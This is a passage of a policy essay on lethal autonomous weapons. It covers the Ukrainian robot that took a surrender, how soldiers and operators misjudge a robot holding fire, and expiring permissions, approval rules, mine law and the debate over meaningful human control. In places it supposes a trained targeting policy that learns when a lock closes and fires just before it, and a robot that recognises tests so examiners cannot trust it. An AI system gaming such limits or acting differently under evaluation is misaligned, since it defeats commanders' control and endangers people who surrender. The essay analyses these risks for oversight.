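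A human operator was therefore very probably in control, though the public evidence comes mostly from the manufacturer and from Ukrainian media. Litnarovych, in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers on the Front*, names the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade as the unit, citing the outlet's own sources. Discussing such surrenders in *A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender to* (2026), DevDroid's head of research says only that he suspects soldiers were nearby and aerial drones were supporting the mission. The video is good evidence that people will surrender to a machine with a gun, but not that an autonomous weapon can recognise surrender or hold fire because of it.

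It was probably not the first such surrender. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) reports that a video by President Zelenskyy described a July 2025 skirmish in which Russian troops surrendered to Ukrainian robots.

Before the three men came out, they could learn little from the robot holding fire, because it may not have had a shot. They may have known more from other sources, since Ukraine has published instructions for surrendering to drones. According to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*, soldiers could arrange a time by text message and follow a drone out with their hands up. The captors also had a use for living prisoners, whom Ukraine could trade for its own. DevDroid's statement, as Litnarovych quotes it, boasted that "the exchange fund has been replenished".

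Once the men were in the open with their hands raised, Article 41 protected them, and the operator was legally required to hold fire. Each second without a shot was evidence that whoever controlled the gun would spare them. But they could get that evidence only by first walking out in front of a machine gun, and it didn't show whether any other weapon in the area would fire on them. After surrendering, one of the men looked up nervously at the sky, apparently watching for a drone.

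## What follows for trust and control if the two cannot be told apart?

The three soldiers near Lyman had to decide whether to come out without knowing what the robot's operator would do. People in that position can mistake waiting for restraint and be shot when they come out, or they can hide from or destroy a machine that would have left them alone.

### Who pays for each mistake

| Who | Takes waiting for restraint | Takes restraint for waiting |
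|---|---|---|
| Threatened person | Comes out to surrender, and the robot shoots him | Stays under shellfire when he could have surrendered |
| Operator | Stops watching, and the robot fires on someone he would have spared | Recalls a robot that was working properly |
| Nearby civilians | Go back to a field that the gun still covers | Abandon a farm they could have kept working |
| Opposing force | Moves troops past the robot and loses them | Attacks the robot, gives away its own position and perhaps breaks a truce |

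Suppose the man behind the farm wall has a 10 per cent chance of dying from shellfire if he stays there. If he comes out with his hands up, a restrained robot will let him walk to safety, but a waiting one will ignore his surrender and have a 90 per cent chance of killing him. If p is the probability that the robot is waiting, coming out is safer only if 0.9p is less than 0.1, so he needs to be about 89 per cent sure that the robot is restrained. In the earlier example of a robot that may recognise its tests, an examiner could never become more than 56 per cent confident of this. On that evidence he should stay behind the wall, even if the robot is restrained.

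An enemy patrol with a rocket launcher has an easier choice. Firing uses up a rocket and reveals the patrol's position, which might be as bad as a 2 per cent chance of losing a soldier. If a waiting robot would kill one of them with probability 0.9, the patrol should fire once p, the probability that the robot is waiting, exceeds about 2 per cent. So it makes sense for the patrol to destroy a robot that is 97 per cent likely to be restrained, just as troops in Ukraine shoot at motionless drones that may be dead. Destroying the robot also removes the only thing the man behind the wall could have surrendered to.

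The same reasoning can end a truce. A commander might face a line of robots that have held fire since a ceasefire began. He would lose 20 soldiers by attacking them and 60 if they made a surprise attack. If he counts only those losses, his best choice is to attack once he thinks the chance that they are waiting to strike is above one in three. Including the deaths in the renewed war would raise that threshold, but a frightened commander may overlook them.

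### How operators come to trust a machine too much or too little

The robot's operator knows more than the man or the patrol because he can read its mission file and any log it keeps, but he still has to decide how closely to watch it. Psychologists speak of automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and of algorithm aversion when they reject its good advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could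 change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little. A changed answer isn't always a mistake, though, because the advice was often right.

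A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separates changes to a right answer from changes to a wrong one. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets. Training may explain the difference, but the study doesn't claim to prove it. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct during practice against 52 per cent for the public.

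Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of the public's rounds and 44 per cent of the cadets'. These figures are probably too high. Each of the 702 members of the public had five easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 1,580 easier rounds had advice. The paper's total is 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct answer and the participant had no reason to change it.

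A robot holding fire is most likely to cause an error of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Neither experiment covers this error. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could measure only the opposite error, acting on bad advice. They cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with constantly accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. If the same is true of armed robots, a month of uneventful holds could make an operator less likely to notice the one that is about to end in a shot.

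Both kinds of misplaced trust have contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents with American Patriot missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to crews' habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading.

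Operators may soon spend more time monitoring AI systems and make fewer decisions themselves. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

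### Limits that work whatever the robot's reason

Armies can limit what a robot does without finding out why it holds fire. The simplest way is to give it permission to strike that expires. An officer might authorise the farm robot to fire for five minutes. A lock then disconnects the trigger until someone renews the permission, so the robot cannot fire whether it was restrained or waiting. Inspectors can also check that the lock works far more easily than they can determine the robot's motives.

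A robot that takes the deadline into account may shoot because of it. Suppose the man is equally likely to leave the wall at any moment in the next ten minutes. As before, he steps into the open with probability 0.7 and slips away through the barn with probability 0.3. After five minutes there is a 50 per cent chance that he is still behind the wall. If he is, a robot that maximises its chance of a hit will take the poor shot, with its 0.4 chance, in the last second before the lock closes, although it would have kept waiting without the deadline.

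Engineers can avoid this by keeping the expiry time out of the targeting software's inputs, so that the lock closes without warning. But a policy trained with the lock in place might still learn roughly when it closes.

The five-minute limit also has a military drawback. In the same example, with a lock that the robot can't anticipate, the limit halves its chance of hitting the man from 63 to about 32 per cent. A jammer can block the renewal, and a radio signal to a hidden drone may reveal it. An enemy who learns how long permissions usually last can wait for them to expire.

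Armies could also require fresh human approval before a robot fires on someone it has already spared. The rule might apply once a person has been in clear view and within range for ten seconds. The robot might not recognise that person after losing sight of them, so it would be safer to apply the rule to everyone in the area.

This rule can backfire too, because it makes waiting less likely to end in a hit. If approval arrived in time only 60 per cent of the time, waiting for the man to step out would give the robot a 0.6 × 0.63, or about 0.38, chance of hitting him. That is less than the 0.4 chance of hitting him over the wall, so a designer who cared only about hits would have the robot fire at once. The rule protects people only if something also restrains the first shot, such as requiring approval for it too.

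Approval means little if the operator just confirms the advice on the screen. In the aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A control console could likewise have the operator enter what he sees before it displays the robot's assessment. That would take a few more seconds, during which the man being assessed might start shooting at somebody.

Any rule that depends on a human is hardest to keep where radio links are worst. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. It also reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their pilots.

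Expiry and approval don't help someone who can't see whether they are in force, but a visible safe state would. The gun might have a large painted bar that holds the bolt open and prevents it from firing. This would be harder to fake than a lamp or a recorded message, though an army could still fit a false bar, so neutral inspectors would have to examine the design beforehand. The bar doesn't show whether a drone overhead is safe. It also lets the enemy see when the robot can't fire and is safe to attack, and removing the bar takes time.

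Finally, a robot could withdraw by default if a set period passes without an order to fire or stay. Civilians could then return to their fields sooner, and troops would have less reason to destroy a machine that was leaving. But armies use ground robots partly to hold ground. If the robot that defended a Ukrainian position for 45 days had left whenever its link failed, Russian soldiers could have jammed the link and taken the position. An ambush drone may not have enough battery to fly home, and if it switches itself off by the road instead, its explosive stays there.

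### What mine law already requires

States regulated weapons that stay active unattended long before drones existed. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. It also requires anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. The convention's wording covers only mines that explode on contact, not the influence mines that count passing ships.

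Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1996, limits how many anti-personnel mines may stay live after an army scatters them from a distance. At least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. These limits apply whether a mine has not exploded because nobody stepped on it or because its fuse is faulty.

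Whether an ambush drone counts as a mine is debatable. The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground and designed to be "exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". A drone that lies still and detonates by itself when a truck passes fits this definition well, but one whose pilot watches the road doesn't, because the pilot triggers the attack.

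The hard case is a drone that detects a truck, takes off, chases it and explodes on impact. One could call it a mine because the victim's arrival sets off the attack and no human decides anything at that moment. But the truck's presence only starts a flight, during which the drone's software may still reject the target. A mine also cannot pursue anyone, and its designers expect it to explode where it was laid.

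Classifying the drone as a mine would not shorten its wait much, because even the longest ambush a Ukrainian commander has claimed, two weeks, is well within the 30-day limit. The rules would matter more for drones left in place afterwards. The protocol accepts an irreversibly drained battery as a form of self-deactivation, but a drone with solar panels would not meet that condition. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines altogether, so a drone designed to be set off by people on foot would be illegal for its parties.

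### The American limits on time and area

Labeling a weapon a mine could also remove a safeguard. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in American weapons, excludes mines. Its 2023 edition requires other autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within the time frame and area the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

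This combines an expiring permission with fresh approval, but without fixed numbers, so a commander who intends a two-week ambush can set a two-week limit. The directive also calls for weapons that give operators clear feedback on their status and that trained operators can deactivate. These provisions help the operator, but the man behind the wall cannot know what time limit applies to him or whether the robot is American.

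The directive may have changed in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The White House wanted the update to keep pace with AI and ensure that the military adopts systems "that respect the chain of command". *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the administration announced the memorandum in early June, which puts the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, or whether a new edition would keep the limits on time and area.

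### Can a wait be under control?

Campaigners and diplomats have argued since 2013 about "meaningful human control", a phrase that Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced when he called for human control over individual attacks. On a strict reading, a drone that waits out of contact with its operators fails this standard, even if its commander planned the ambush carefully.

Wood (2026) rejects the strict reading in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He argues that a commander can control a weapon by choosing its targets, area and conditions beforehand, even if nobody can recall it after launch. His main comparison is with an office thermostat, which he sets to 72 degrees Fahrenheit and which runs the heating and cooling without him. He thinks the thermostat stays under his control even if it is a smart model that learns how warm he feels and he can change the setting only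 early in the morning.

Suppose a colleague visits whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous, and the thermostat lowers the temperature because Wood is wearing a thick sweater. Wood thinks the thermostat was still under control and that he was at fault for not thinking of his guest. He calls systems like this "will-extending" because they carry out what their user has decided, and contrasts them with "will-offloading" systems.

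On Wood's account, a robot is under control if it does what its commander wanted, whether that is letting a man come to 30 metres before firing or never firing on people. The argument therefore supports holding the commander responsible in both cases, but it doesn't help anyone tell the two robots apart. The man at the farm is in the visitor's position, because the machine may be under perfect control and still harm him.

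The argument is weaker if the commander doesn't know which rule his robot follows. Wood knows that his thermostat aims at a comfortable temperature. But if a robot has learned to wait until people come closer because its developers penalised wasted shots, its commander did not choose that delay. He chose the area and the hours, but it is doubtful that the delay extends his will. Wood also assumes that the people who build and use these weapons act in good faith, which an enemy soldier can't safely assume.

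Long waits are also a problem because commanders change their minds. If a truce begins on the second day of a two-week ambush, the drone keeps acting on an intention its commander no longer has. A permission that expires at least limits how old that intention can be.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes recording such intentions in an "advance control directive", similar to the advance care directives in which patients set out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The directive would record what a commander authorises a weapon to do when events move too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. Devitt includes slow operations because people lose concentration when a machine hibernates or rarely acts.

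Before signing the directive, commanders would work with the system in exercises and simulations. The simulations would be sped up, so an officer could watch a week-long roadside mission in an hour and judge each moment when the drone might strike. After deployment, investigators could compare what the weapon did with what the directive allowed. Devitt also suggests that the machine's logbook could skip uneventful stretches and alert a person when something changes or is ambiguous. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat, already works partly this way, with people taking over remotely when it has to avoid a collision.

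A directive for an ambush drone could state what the drone may wait for, when it must stop waiting and which changes require it to call a human. But Devitt offers only a method, and the legal requirements and operational limits for each weapon still have to be worked out. She also considers it an open question whether autonomous systems are predictable enough. Another weakness of the medical comparison is that a commander signs a directive about other people's lives, not about her own body as a patient does.

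In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose shifting the debate from control to command. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a leader states the aim, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose how to act. Hepworth and colleagues believe that insisting on control would mean micromanaging increasingly autonomous robots.

Mission command depends on trust, which Hepworth and colleagues describe as resting on competence at the assigned task. A lieutenant who lets an enemy patrol pass can explain her reasons, so her captain can decide whether to rely on her timing again. When a robot holds fire for an unknown reason, its commander has much less information for making that decision. Hepworth and colleagues judge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

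### The case for never targeting people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews. Devitt recounts that the ICRC is concerned about the difficulty of anticipating and limiting these weapons' effects and about the loss of human judgement over the use of force. The ICRC also wants effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time.

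A ban on targeting people would make it much less important why an autonomous robot holds fire on a person, because it could never lawfully fire on one. The ban would also be easier to test than a conditional rule, because a single strike on a realistic human figure, at any time or range, would reveal a breach.

The ban would still leave the man with some of his doubts. He can't tell an autonomous robot from one with a human at the controls, and the human could lawfully shoot him if he is an enemy soldier. A rule against targeting people also doesn't protect everyone near a permitted target. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, for example, was probably aiming at propane tanks. Under the ban, robots that had lost their radio links could not fire on infantry attacking their position, and a government that expects its enemies to ignore the rule will find that hard to accept.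 Semafor reports that one British official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

Anews reports that governments at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group may recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference did not give an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding one, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

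According to Yeni Şafak, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the result a "watered-down mandate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

The expert group's 2023 report listed limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation among the measures for states to take when necessary. Press accounts of the November conference do not make clear whether the text the experts adopted in September 2026 keeps those limits, and mention no rule on holding fire. If the group uses its full two years, it will finish in late 2028, and states would then have to ratify any binding protocol.
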